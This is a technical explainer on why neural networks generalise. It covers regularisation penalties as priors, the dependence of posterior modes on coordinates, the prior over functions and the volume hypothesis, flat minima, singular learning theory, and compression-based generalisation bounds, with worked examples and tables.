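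A squared penalty (λ/2)w² corresponds to a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. An absolute-value penalty λ|w| corresponds to a Laplace prior with density (λ/2)e^(−λ|w|), which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails. If z is a single measurement of an unknown weight w with standard normal noise, the squared penalty gives the estimate z/(1 + λ). The absolute-value penalty moves z towards zero by λ and gives exactly zero if |z| is at most λ. With λ = 1, the squared penalty turns measurements of 0.6 and 3 into estimates of 0.3 and 1.5, and the absolute-value penalty turns them into 0 and 2. The absolute-value penalty, known in regression as the lasso, therefore gives sparse solutions, in which many weights are exactly zero.

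The match with a prior is inexact because the implied variance can depend on the amount of data, which a true prior's would not. Most programs minimise the average log loss, not the total. Adding (λ/2)w² to an average over n examples corresponds to a prior variance of 1/(nλ), so keeping λ fixed while collecting more data narrows the prior. Even the λ proportional to 1/√n that gave the best stability bound implies a variance that shrinks like 1/√n.

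Lemm (2001), in *Empirical risk minimization*, contrasts the Bayesian reading with one in which the penalty is only a technical device that makes the minimisation well defined. Its strength can then be chosen using validation data, on which the error is measured without the penalty, and the loss need not be a log loss. Someone who uses the lasso also need not believe in the Laplace prior. A weight drawn from that prior has zero probability of being exactly zero, so the zeros in the solution come from reporting the posterior mode, not from a prior belief that some weights are zero.

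### One prior, several modes

Suppose a coin lands heads three times in three tosses, and the prior on p, the probability of heads, is uniform. The posterior density of p is then proportional to p³, so its mode is p = 1.

The same coin can be described by its log-odds, a = ln(p/(1 − p)). Every range of a must have the same probability as the matching range of p, so the density of a is the density of p multiplied by dp/da, which equals p(1 − p). The posterior density of a is therefore proportional to p⁴(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.8. The mode has moved from p = 1 to p = 0.8, although the prior and the data are the same.

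| Summary of the posterior | Value of p |
|---|---|
| Mode in p | 1 |
| Mode in log-odds | 0.80 |
| Mean of p, computed in either coordinate | 0.80 |
| Mean of the log-odds, converted to p | 0.86 |
| Median | 0.84 |

The mean of p stays the same because it averages over possible coins, weighting them by probability instead of density. It also gives the best forecast of the next toss. A forecast q has an expected log loss of −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.8. The forecast q = 1 has infinite expected loss because tails has a probability of 0.2.

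*The Impact of Reparameterization on Point Estimates* (Carpenter, 2016), a case study for the statistical language Stan, works through four successes in ten trials with a uniform prior. The posterior mode is at p = 0.40 when computed in p and at p = 0.42 when computed in log-odds, but the mean of p is 0.42 in both. Carpenter concludes that modes are "mere side effects of parameterizations". *On Reparameterization Invariant Bayesian Point Estimates and Credible Regions* (2021) notes that the mean also depends on which coordinate is averaged, as the fourth row of the table shows. The median avoids this for a single parameter, but it has no simple equivalent for several.

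The choice of coordinates can put the mode almost anywhere. In the coordinate c = p⁴, the posterior for the coin is uniform, so it has no single mode. If a coordinate changes very slowly around some value of p, the probability near that value falls within a short interval, so the density there is high. Qiu and colleagues note that this can make any parameter setting of any model the mode.

The formula for a criterion therefore does not determine the prior it implies. The criterion −4 ln p − ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.8, is the log loss on three heads plus −ln p − ln(1 − p). This extra term corresponds to a uniform prior on p for someone working in log-odds, but to a prior proportional to p(1 − p), which favours fair coins, for someone working in p. Both get the same estimate, but they disagree about which coins were likely beforehand. Leaving out the penalty does not remove the ambiguity.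 Minimising the log loss alone gives p = 1 in any coordinates, but it corresponds to a flat prior in whichever coordinates one uses, and a flat prior on p is not flat on log-odds.

Coordinates also influence which priors people choose. Stan's *Reparameterization and Change of Variables* cites Andrew Gelman's observation that a new parametrisation tends to suggest new models, because people favour familiar families of distributions.

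*Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors* (Cerquides, 2021) proposes a mode that does not depend on coordinates. This mode maximises density relative to a volume based on Fisher information, which reflects how easily data can distinguish one value of p from a nearby one. For the three heads, the adjusted density is proportional to p^3.5 (1 − p)^0.5, and the mode is 0.875. *Invariant Bayesian estimation on manifolds* also defines the mode relative to a volume, and criticises the usual estimate for depending "upon the whim of the person making the estimate". Both proposals remove the dependence on coordinates, but they still require a choice of volume.

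For larger models, Qiu and colleagues tested a criterion that selects the most probable function instead of the most probable parameters. It adds a correction based on how strongly the model's outputs respond to its parameters. In a regression problem whose weights passed through a curved function, the corrected criterion predicted better and overfitted less. For neural networks, however, it can have useless solutions with infinite density, and it can take orders of magnitude more computation. It also depends on the inputs used to compare functions. Qiu and colleagues therefore tried an approximation that needs less computation on networks. Ordinary penalised training was often just as accurate, although the approximation tended to give better-calibrated probabilities. A mode that depends on coordinates can still predict well, but its success is not evidence for the prior that its penalty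 seems to express.

### How multiplying parameters changes a penalty

Neural networks multiply parameters from different layers, so a penalty on the parameters can be a quite different penalty on the function. The simplest case writes one weight as a product, w = uv, and penalises (u² + v²)/2. For any u and v,

(u² + v²)/2 = |uv| + (|u| − |v|)²/2

The loss depends only on the product w = uv. For a given w, the penalty (u² + v²)/2 is smallest when |u| = |v|, where it equals |w|. Minimising loss(uv) + λ(u² + v²)/2 therefore gives the same w as minimising loss(w) + λ|w|. *Lasso, fractional norm and structured sparse estimation using a Hadamard product parametrization* (2016) states this result for vectors of weights. Weight decay is a squared penalty on u and v, so it favours sparse solutions in this model. In the earlier example with λ = 1, a measurement of 0.6 now gives w = 0, and a measurement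 of 3 gives w = 2, with u = v = √2.

If u and v are independent normal variables, the density of their product w is infinite at zero, so the prior on w is not a Laplace distribution, whose density is finite there. The absolute-value penalty appears because training finds the u and v with the smallest penalty for each w, whereas the prior on w averages over all pairs with that product.

With K factors, the lowest penalty for a given w is (K/2)|w|^(2/K), because the squares of the factors have a fixed product, so their sum is lowest when they are equal. More factors strengthen the preference for a few large weights. The table compares the penalties for one weight of 1 and for four weights of 0.25.

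| Factors per weight | Penalty on w | One weight of 1 | Four weights of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w²/2 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 2 | \|w\| | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.5\|w\|^(2/3) | 1.50 | 2.38 |
| 4 | 2\|w\|^(1/2) | 2.00 | 4.00 |

These penalties are useful only if training can minimise them. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization*, give an example in which it cannot. The loss is (w − 1)², the weight is w = y^K for an odd K such as 3, and training starts at y = −1. With small constant steps, gradient descent never reaches a positive y, because the gradient contains the factor y^(K−1), which vanishes near zero. They solve this by adjusting the step size separately for each weight, which also changes the implied penalty. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, their method gave sparser networks than an absolute-value penalty did, with similar test accuracy.

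In a linear network, what weight decay favours depends on how the layers are connected:

- In a diagonal network, each input has its own hidden unit. *Precise asymptotics of reweighted least-squares algorithms for linear diagonal networks* (2024) identifies this network with the product form above, and *Smoothing the Edges* (2023) reports that, with one hidden layer and weight decay, it has the same global minimum as the lasso.
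- In a fully connected network with one hidden layer, the overall matrix is a product W = AB. If the hidden layer is wide enough, the lowest value of half the sum of squared parameters is the sum of W's singular values, the factors by which W stretches space along its main directions. Weight decay then favours matrices that use few directions, but not necessarily ones with many zero entries. With L layers of weights, the penalty becomes L/2 times the sum of the singular values raised to the power 2/L.
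- If a fully connected network has a single output, W is one row of weights w, and its only singular value is the length ‖w‖. With one hidden layer, weight decay penalises ‖w‖, which gives no reason to set individual weights to zero.

A diagonal network and a fully connected one with a single output can thus compute the same functions and be trained with the same weight decay, yet be biased towards different functions.

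A ReLU unit outputs max(0, b·x), which the next layer multiplies by a weight a. Doubling b and halving a leaves the function unchanged, so the identity for uv applies again, and the lowest value of (a² + ‖b‖²)/2 under such rescaling is |a|‖b‖. For a network with one hidden layer, weight decay is therefore an absolute-value penalty on the strengths of the hidden units. It favours networks with few active units, though each active unit may use all its inputs. In deeper ReLU networks, the squared weights into each hidden unit have the same sum as the squared weights out of it at any minimum, since rescaling could otherwise lower the penalty. The penalty no longer splits into a separate term for each unit, because units in later layers share the earlier ones.

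Some of these models favour sparse solutions even without weight decay, an effect of the optimiser that a later section covers.

### A polynomial of degree 150

Wilson uses the polynomial of degree 150 mentioned earlier to argue that a suitable penalty can replace a limit on the size of the class. The model is f(x) = w_0 + w_1 x + … + w_J x^J, and training minimises the log loss plus the sum of γ^j w_j², with γ greater than 1. The penalty is heavier on the coefficients of higher powers, so the model can fit complex data but uses these powers only when the data require them.

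A small calculation shows how much the fit depends on γ. Suppose the data are three points on the line y = x, at x = −1, 0 and 1. Every odd power of x passes through all three, so infinitely many high-degree polynomials fit them exactly. In the exact fit with the lowest penalty, the coefficient of x^j is proportional to γ^(−j) for each odd j. The table shows this fit's value at x = 0.5, where the line's value is 0.5.

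| Highest power allowed | Equal penalty (γ = 1) | γ = 2 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.313 | 0.425 | 0.496 |
| 15 | 0.083 | 0.400 | 0.496 |
| 150 | 0.009 | 0.400 | 0.496 |

If the penalty is the same for every coefficient, raising the degree to 150 ruins the prediction at x = 0.5, because the fit is spread over the 75 odd powers of x and all but the lowest few are almost zero there. If the penalty grows with the power, degrees 15 and 150 give practically the same curve. Wilson describes the preferred fit to data on a straight line as the line itself. A squared penalty only comes close to that line here, because it makes the higher coefficients small but not zero.

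The same contrast underlies Wilson's criticism of Christopher Bishop's textbook *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006). Bishop compares polynomials by their marginal likelihood, the probability a model assigns to the training data, averaged over its prior, and finds that an intermediate degree does best. Wilson calls this result "an artifact of a bad prior", because Bishop's prior gives every coefficient the same variance. With the penalty above, coefficient j has a prior variance of 1/(2γ^j), and the variance of f(1) is the sum of these terms. For γ = 1, it is 8 at degree 15 and 75.5 at degree 150, so most functions drawn from the high-degree prior have large values near the edge of the data. For γ = 2, it is very close to 1 at both degrees, so adding terms hardly changes the prior. Bishop's calculation is correct for his prior but does not justify a general preference for polynomials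 of intermediate degree.

A penalty that weights all coefficients equally when x is measured in one unit weights them unequally in another. If we measure x in units half as large, its values double, so coefficient j shrinks by a factor of 2^j. The equal penalty in the old units is then the penalty with γ = 4 in the new ones.

Goldblum and colleagues tested a penalty that grows with the square of the power on three targets: a cosine, x², and a polynomial of degree 10. They added noise to the labels and averaged the error over 100 training sets of each size. The penalised high-degree polynomial did at least as well as a low-degree one on small samples, and at least as well as an unpenalised high-degree one on large samples. Wilson reports a similar result for degrees 2 and 15. The comparison slightly overstates the case for using one prior for all problems, because Goldblum and colleagues made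 the penalty ten times weaker for the degree-10 target.

They also tried the idea on image classifiers, mixing the outputs of a small network (GoogLeNet) and a larger one (ViT-B/16) and penalising the larger network's share.

| Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Penalised mixture | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |

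The mixture matched the better network on two of the datasets but scored about three points lower on CIFAR-100. A mixture with a different large network, Swin-B, avoided that drop.

A flexible model with a penalty can fit almost any data, but Ebtekar and colleagues point out that it avoids overfitting only if the penalty suits the problem. Their example of an unsuitable penalty is a preference for low-degree polynomials when the true function is a staircase, such as x rounded down to a multiple of ten. A short program can compute this function, but a low-degree polynomial fits it very badly.

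## How much of parameter space each function occupies

A prior on parameters affects predictions only through the functions that the parameters compute. Many parameter settings of a neural network can compute the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. The prior probability of a function f, written P(f), is the probability that parameters drawn at random from the prior compute f. Some researchers argue that this prior over functions explains most of the success of large networks and that the training algorithm plays a minor role. Others have found that trained networks predict much better than random networks that fit the same data.

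### Random parameters favour simple functions

The parameter-function map takes each parameter setting to the function it computes. This map is very uneven even for a single threshold unit. Suppose the unit has seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when their weighted sum is positive. There are 128 possible input patterns and 2^128 ways to label them. If each weight is independently equally likely to be positive or negative, the unit outputs 0 on every pattern with probability 1/128, because this happens exactly when no weight is positive. If all labellings were equally likely, this function would have a probability of about 3 × 10^(−39).

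Unlike a single unit, a deep network can compute most of the 2^128 functions of seven binary inputs. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) drew the parameters of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function each draw produced. They measured a function's complexity K by how short a standard compression method could make its list of 128 outputs. The probability P(f) of drawing a particular function f fell roughly exponentially as K rose, but the number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K. The two effects nearly cancelled in this network, so random draws produced simple and complex functions about equally often.

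In the same experiment, Mingard and colleagues tested whether this bias matters for learning. With tanh units, a wider spread of initial weights makes random functions more complex, so they weakened the bias by raising the standard deviation of those weights from 1 to 8. They trained both versions to fit 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. The weakly biased network made far more errors on simple targets, and both did badly on very complex ones. A learner that chose uniformly among the 2^64 labellings consistent with the training data did no better than chance. The weakly biased network still gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability, but that was not enough to offset the huge number of complex functions.

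This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the experimenters changed the bias themselves. But larger initial weights also change how gradient descent behaves, so the experiment does not completely isolate the prior's effect.

### Comparing random networks with trained ones

One can get predictions from P(f) alone by drawing networks at random and keeping only those that fit the training set S. Each function that fits then has probability P(f)/P(S), where P(S) is the proportion of all draws that fit. These probabilities form a Bayesian posterior, and the procedure uses no gradients.

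In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared this posterior with the functions that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) finds. The networks' main task was to tell odd digits from even ones in MNIST, with 10,000 training images and 100 test images. They treated two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to the test images, which leaves 2^100 possible functions. Random networks almost never fit 10,000 images, so the researchers used a Gaussian process, which describes random networks exactly in the limit of infinite width, to get the posterior. They compared a million posterior samples with a million SGD runs of a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units.

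The two methods had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the runs, and likewise for the samples. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. The two distributions were also similar for pictures of clothing, film reviews and a small set of radar measurements. On the radar data, SGD had a lower error than the posterior, 4.59% against 5.41%.

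The agreement is less surprising than one might think from the number 2^100. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so the probability of a function is roughly a product of the error rates on single images. Any two accurate learners that tend to misclassify the same images would therefore give similar probabilities to the same functions.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested networks of finite width in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. Their "guess and check" algorithm draws every parameter uniformly between −1 and 1, and repeats until a network classifies the whole training set correctly. According to the paper's slides, they used two-class problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 2 to 32 training examples and a network of over 10,000 parameters. The network could fit the training set while misclassifying 10,000 test examples, but networks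 found by guessing predicted about as well as networks trained by SGD. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, according to which solutions that generalise well take up much more of parameter space than solutions that generalise badly.

Guess and check is feasible only for tiny training sets. A classifier that guesses labels by coin toss would need about 4.3 billion attempts to fit 32 labels, and each further example doubles this. Chiang and colleagues used other gradient-free searches for larger samples, but acknowledged that these do not test the volume hypothesis directly. They also compared guess and check with SGD only at equal training loss, after rescaling the weights, and noted that SGD would otherwise have done much better.

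Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the apparent tie between SGD and guess and check to poor initial weights for SGD. Weights drawn between −1 and 1 produce large scores, so the log loss almost vanishes as soon as the network labels the training examples correctly, and SGD nearly stops. They trained 2,000 networks to tell 0 from 7 with 16 examples. With these weights, SGD reached 83.6% test accuracy and guess and check 82.8%. With the smaller initial weights normally used in practice, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and check did not improve, because rescaling a layer of these networks leaves the predicted labels unchanged.

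They also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted the training set perfectly, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost all cases. At this sample size, the best solutions therefore occupy only a small part of the volume.

Guessing can still work in principle when the sample is large. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, summarise an argument from earlier theoretical work. If a random draw produces the target function with probability p, guess and check needs at most about 1/p attempts on average. This in effect chooses from a list of 1/p functions, so the bound for finite classes limits the error to about ln(1/p)/n. With 10,000 examples, the limit is 0.7% even if only one draw in 10^30 gives the target. The argument works only if p is reasonably large. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the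 bias towards simple functions is the basic fact, since whether the high-volume functions predict well depends on the target.

### Marginal likelihood and the Occam factor

The proportion P(S) of random networks that fit the training set is a special case of the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training data averaged over the prior. David MacKay popularised a useful approximation to it in the early 1990s. For a model with one parameter,

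marginal likelihood ≈ (probability of the data at the best parameter value) × (width of the posterior / width of the prior)

MacKay called the second factor the Occam factor. If the prior for a parameter covers an interval of length 10 and the data narrow it to an interval of length 0.1, the factor is 0.01. The model then loses ln 100, or 4.6 nats, compared with a model that had the best value built in. With d parameters, the factors multiply. Each posterior width normally shrinks like 1/√n, so the total penalty grows like (d/2) ln n. Adding this penalty to the total log loss gives the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for choosing between models.

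A model with a higher marginal likelihood can have a higher generalisation error. Suppose that the average of 100 measurements with standard normal noise is 0.3, which is also the true mean. Model A fixes the mean at 0. Model B estimates it, starting from a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1,000. On new measurements, A's expected log loss is 0.045 nats above the minimum and B's is almost exactly at the minimum. Yet A's marginal likelihood is 111 times B's.

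The reason is that the marginal likelihood equals the probability of the first measurement, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Its negative logarithm is the total log loss of forecasting the data in order, starting with no data. B's prior spreads over thousands of units, which adds about 6.9 nats to its loss on the first measurement. B falls a little further behind A while it is still locating the mean, then gains about 0.045 nats on A per measurement, so it would overtake A only after about 210 measurements. Generalisation error depends on the forecast made after all the data, so early mistakes don't affect it. Scoring only the later forecasts removes most of this discrepancy.

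The marginal likelihood also measures the log loss of forecasts averaged over the posterior. Models can rank differently when each is judged by a single trained network, especially if the measure is error rate.

### Flat and sharp minima

A wide posterior means that many nearby parameter settings fit the data almost equally well. The idea that networks at these wide minima predict better is older than the volume hypothesis. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) cites Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who defined a flat minimum as a parameter vector inside a large region of similarly low error.

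One argument for flat minima is that their weights can be specified less precisely. If a weight between −1 and 1 can vary over an interval of length 0.2 without harm, specifying it takes log₂(2/0.2), or about 3.3 bits. An interval of length 0.002 requires about 10 bits, so a sharp solution can store more accidental detail about the sample. Another argument is that the expected loss has its minimum in a slightly different place from the training loss, and this shift raises the loss more when the minimum is sharp. If the minimum moves by 0.1, the loss rises by 0.005 when its second derivative is 1 and by 5 when it is 1,000.

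*Entropic gradient descent algorithms and wide flat minima* (2020) provides some experimental support. It reports that local entropy, a measure of how much low-loss volume surrounds a solution, predicted generalisation well in both shallow and modern deep networks.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (Laurent Dinh and colleagues, 2017) raised a fundamental objection. Rescaling the weights into and out of a ReLU unit, as described earlier, leaves the function unchanged but can greatly change the curvature of the loss. For example, if a network outputs ab for an input of 1, with a and b positive, and the loss is (ab − 1)², then every pair with ab = 1 is a minimum with largest curvature 2(a² + b²). This is 4 at a = b = 1 and about 20,000 at a = 0.01 and b = 100, although both settings make identical predictions on every input. Larger rescaling factors can make the curvature arbitrarily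 large without changing the function.

Measuring the volume of the flat region instead of its curvature does not help by itself. For a given a, the values of b with loss below ε form an interval of length 2√ε/a, and integrating this length over all positive a gives an infinite area. Dinh and colleagues proved a similar result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, so this kind of volume cannot distinguish one minimum from another. Flatness depends on the coordinates, as does the position of a posterior mode.

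Several measures avoid the problem. Multiplying the curvature in the direction of a by a² gives 2a²b², which is 2 at all these minima. Another measure is the lowest curvature among all rescaled copies of a network, which here is 4, at a = b. Weight decay also favours this balanced copy. Peleg and Hein avoid parameters altogether by dividing the network's score by the fastest rate at which the score can change with the input, which gives a lower limit on how far an input is from the decision boundary. The prior probability P(f) also avoids the problem, since it includes every rescaled copy of the function, weighted by a prior with finite total mass.

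A measure can be unaffected by rescaling and still fail to predict generalisation. Theorists have studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer that learn whether two input bits differ, where the many other bits are irrelevant. They proved that all the flattest solutions generalise if the hidden units have no constant term. If the units do have constant terms, one of the flattest solutions is wrong on every unseen input. Flatness can help predict generalisation in one architecture but not in another. A later section discusses comparisons of flatness between language models with equal loss.

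### Singular learning theory

Curvature gives a poor estimate of volume when the second derivative is zero. Suppose the excess loss near the best parameter value, w = 0, is w² in one model and w⁴ in another. The values with an excess loss below ε = 0.0001 form an interval of length 0.02 in the first model and 0.2 in the second. Dividing ε by 16 shrinks the first interval to a quarter of its length but the second only to half.

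Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes this behaviour by an exponent λ, called the learning coefficient. As ε goes to zero, the volume of parameters with an excess loss below ε scales as ε^λ, apart from possible logarithmic factors. The learning coefficient is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, where the loss curves upwards in every direction, it is d/2. The table assumes a uniform prior between −1 and 1 for each parameter.

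| Excess loss | Parameters | λ | Prior probability of an excess loss below 0.0001 | λ/n for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1 | 1/2 | 1% | 0.00005 |
| w⁴ | 1 | 1/4 | 10% | 0.000025 |
| u² + v² | 2 | 1 | 0.008% | 0.0001 |
| (uv)² | 2 | 1/2 | 5.6% | 0.00005 |

The last row describes a weight written as a product uv whose true value is zero. If u is zero, v can take any value, and vice versa. The model has two parameters but the same learning coefficient as a model with one. Neural networks have many such redundancies, for example when a unit's outgoing weight is zero or when two units cancel. Such models are called singular, and the Bayesian information criterion does not apply to them because it counts every parameter in full.

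The last column gives the expected Bayesian generalisation error, which here means the excess log loss of forecasts averaged over the posterior, for a model class that contains the true distribution. After n examples, the total log loss of a setting with excess loss δ is about nδ nats higher than that of the best setting. The data therefore cannot yet rule out settings whose excess loss is below about 1/n, and these make up roughly n^(−λ) of the prior. The marginal likelihood is about n^(−λ) times the likelihood at the best setting, so the total excess log loss is about λ ln n. The next example adds λ ln(n + 1) − λ ln n, which is approximately λ/n.

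The Bayesian posterior can also favour a worse fit until there is enough data. It concentrates on the region of parameter space where total log loss plus λ ln n is lowest. Suppose that region A has an average loss 0.01 higher than region B but a λ that is lower by 5. The posterior favours A until n reaches about 4,200 and then moves to B. Researchers look for similar transitions in real training runs by sampling settings near the current parameters to estimate a local λ. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that these estimates jump at particular moments in training, as the network forms new internal structure.

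Rescaling does not change the local λ. In the earlier example with ab = 1, λ is 1/2 both at a = b = 1 and at a = 0.01, b = 100. But the band of settings with a loss below 0.0001 is about 0.014 wide at the first point and 0.0002 at the second. λ measures only how fast the band narrows as the loss threshold falls, not its width, which may matter a great deal at realistic sample sizes.

### Whether gradient descent follows the volume

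These theorems are about Bayesian learning, whereas gradient descent follows a path to a single network. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and its connection to SGD as conjectural. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an enthusiastic introduction to singular learning theory, lists the gap between Bayesian learning and SGD as its author's biggest source of doubt.

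The best theoretical reason to expect a connection is the noise in SGD. If one adds normal noise of the right size to each gradient step, which is called Langevin dynamics, the parameters eventually become samples from the posterior. SGD's noise comes from computing each gradient on a random batch of examples. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives conditions under which SGD approximately samples a tempered posterior, which weights the evidence from the data more or less heavily than Bayes' rule does. The steps must be small, the batches must be much smaller than the dataset, and the gradient noise must vary slowly across parameter space. For Langevin dynamics, *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) finds that the parameters are pulled from less singular minima towards more singular ones, and that the pull becomes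 extremely strong near the more singular minima.

Real SGD departs from this picture because it moves through parameter space more slowly late in training than ordinary diffusion would. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) models SGD as diffusion through a porous material. Within a region where λ is constant, it derives a steady state that is again a tempered posterior, adjusted for how easily SGD can reach each parameter setting. This supports a Bayesian description of where SGD settles locally, but does not establish that a region's volume determines how likely SGD is to end up there rather than in a distant region.

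Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) directly estimated volumes in parameter space, using a technique from molecular simulation, in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*. On four tasks, the low-loss states with the largest volume predicted as well as the solutions SGD found, or better, although this advantage faded in wide networks.

By contrast, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that volume can be useless for predicting generalisation where gradient descent succeeds. The task is to recover a low-rank matrix, whose rows are combinations of a few patterns, from a limited number of linear measurements. The learner represents the matrix as a product of weight matrices. As these grow wider, guess and check becomes no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. Earlier theorems show that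 gradient descent from small initial weights still recovers the matrix.

The case of two factors without an activation function shows why. Each entry of the product is a sum of many independent terms, so in the limit the entries are independent normal variables. Fitting some measurements therefore gives no information about measurements in orthogonal directions. Very wide networks still get good results on MNIST because a random network tends to give similar outputs to similar images, so fitting the training images gives some information about new ones.

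Depth has the opposite effect in the same model. Alexander and colleagues proved that, with a suitable prior and no activation function, guess and check improves with depth until it is perfect. In Peleg and Hein's small image experiments, however, guess and check got worse with depth, while SGD got worse or stayed the same.

Part of the conflict comes from the amount of data. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples, while Yang and colleagues used many more. Pakman and colleagues studied intermediate sizes, using ten-class problems and networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. Their algorithm takes a random walk through the weights and avoids each combination of training and test accuracy in proportion to how common it has proved so far. Once the walk visits all combinations equally often, the strength with which it avoids each one gives that combination's volume. The table shows results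 for their smallest network, which has about 76,000 weights. "Random" is the test accuracy at which the volume of weights that fit the training data perfectly is largest.

| Dataset and training images | Random | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
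| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

The lead of gradient-based training over random sampling shrank for all three architectures on both datasets as the number of training images rose from 30 to 600. However, for the deeper network on MNIST, the lead grew again between 300 and 600 images with both training methods. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture's bias becomes increasingly dominant as data accumulate. The near-agreement that Mingard and colleagues found with 10,000 images fits this conclusion.

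The convergence is less complete than the gap in percentage points suggests. On MNIST, the random network in the table made 1.7 times as many errors as the one trained by full-batch gradient descent when there were 30 images, and 2.2 times as many when there were 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The networks are also tiny by current standards, and their binary weights rule out the small adjustments that ordinary training makes.

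The results are also evidence against batch noise as the source of the optimiser's advantage. Full-batch gradient descent, which has no batch noise, was more accurate on average than SGD in 16 of the 18 combinations of dataset, size and architecture. If batch noise caused the advantage, removing it should have brought trained networks closer in accuracy to random ones.

Gradient-based training can also generalise worse than we would expect from the volume. In grokking, a network fits its training data long before it begins to predict new data well. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares the early stage to a liquid that cools too quickly and becomes trapped as a glass. In its experiments, gradient-based optimisers got stuck in minima that did not generalise, even though the low-loss states with the largest volume did.

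## Bounds that charge for the information in the learned model

A model that fits into a very small file cannot contain much detail about its training sample, so it has little room to overfit. This leads to a guarantee for a single trained model, however large the class it came from. The guarantee needs a prior but holds even if the prior is wrong. Since 2017, researchers have obtained informative guarantees of this kind for networks with millions, and later billions, of parameters, usually after compressing what the networks learned.

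### Dividing the failure probability unequally

The bound for a finite class gives every model the same share of the failure probability δ. An unequal division also works, and it extends to infinite lists of models. Before seeing the data, choose a weight P(h) for each model so that the weights add up to at most 1. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a fixed model h, Hoeffding's inequality gives

Pr[R(h) ≥ R_S(h) + t] ≤ e^(−2nt²)

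Set the right-hand side equal to P(h)δ, which is the model's share of the failure probability, and solve for t. The shares add up to at most δ. By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model therefore satisfies

R(h) ≤ R_S(h) + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

Wilson calls this the countable-hypothesis bound and gives the same proof. If every model has weight 1/|H|, the bound reduces to a one-sided version of the bound for finite classes. With unequal weights, the penalty depends on the model that training selects, and the class may contain any number of bad models without affecting the penalty.

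The proof requires only that the weights sum to at most 1 and do not depend on the sample, so the guarantee holds even if the prior describes the world badly. A poor prior does make the guarantee looser. With 50,000 examples and a confidence level of 95%, the penalty is 2.7 percentage points if the prior gives the selected model a weight of 2^(−100), and 8.3 points if it gives a weight of 2^(−1,000). Choosing the weights after seeing the data can make the guarantee false. For example, someone who saw the sample and then gave all the weight to the memorising table from the papaya example would calculate a penalty of 0.5 points for a predictor that is wrong half the time.

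### File size as a prior

A convenient way to set the weights is to store each model h in its own file, with no file being the beginning of another, and let P(h) = 2^(−k), where k is the file's length in bits. A sequence of coin tosses begins with a given k-bit file with probability 2^(−k), and it can begin with only one of the files, so the weights add up to at most 1. With these weights, ln(1/P(h)) is k ln 2. Ordinary compressed files can meet the condition that none is the beginning of another if each has its length written at the start. This adds about 2 log₂ C bits to a file of C bits, or about 27 bits to a file of 10,000.

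The Solomonoff prior takes this idea to its limit by giving each model a weight proportional to 2^(−K(h)), where K(h) is the model's Kolmogorov complexity, measured with programs that meet the same condition. No general method can compute K(h), but the length of any file that reproduces the model gives an upper limit on it. Using a longer file than necessary makes the bound looser but keeps it valid. The decompression program, the architecture and anything else fixed before the data were seen do not count towards this length.

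To calculate a bound, one trains a network by any method, compresses it, and measures the size of the file and the training error of the decompressed network. The table shows the results for 50,000 examples at 95% confidence and leaves out the few bits that encode the file's length. The last column uses the earlier argument for models that make no training errors, again with unequal shares of δ.

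| Size of the compressed model | Penalty added to the training error | Highest possible error rate after no training errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 2.7 points | 0.1% |
| 1,000 bits | 8.3 points | 1.4% |
| 10,000 bits | 26.3 points | 13.0% |
| 100,000 bits | 83.3 points | 75.0% |
| 32 million bits (a million 32-bit parameters) | 1,489 points | 100% |

The penalty reaches 100 points at about 144,000 bits (18 kilobytes), which is about one bit for every eleven parameters in Zhang and colleagues' small Inception network.

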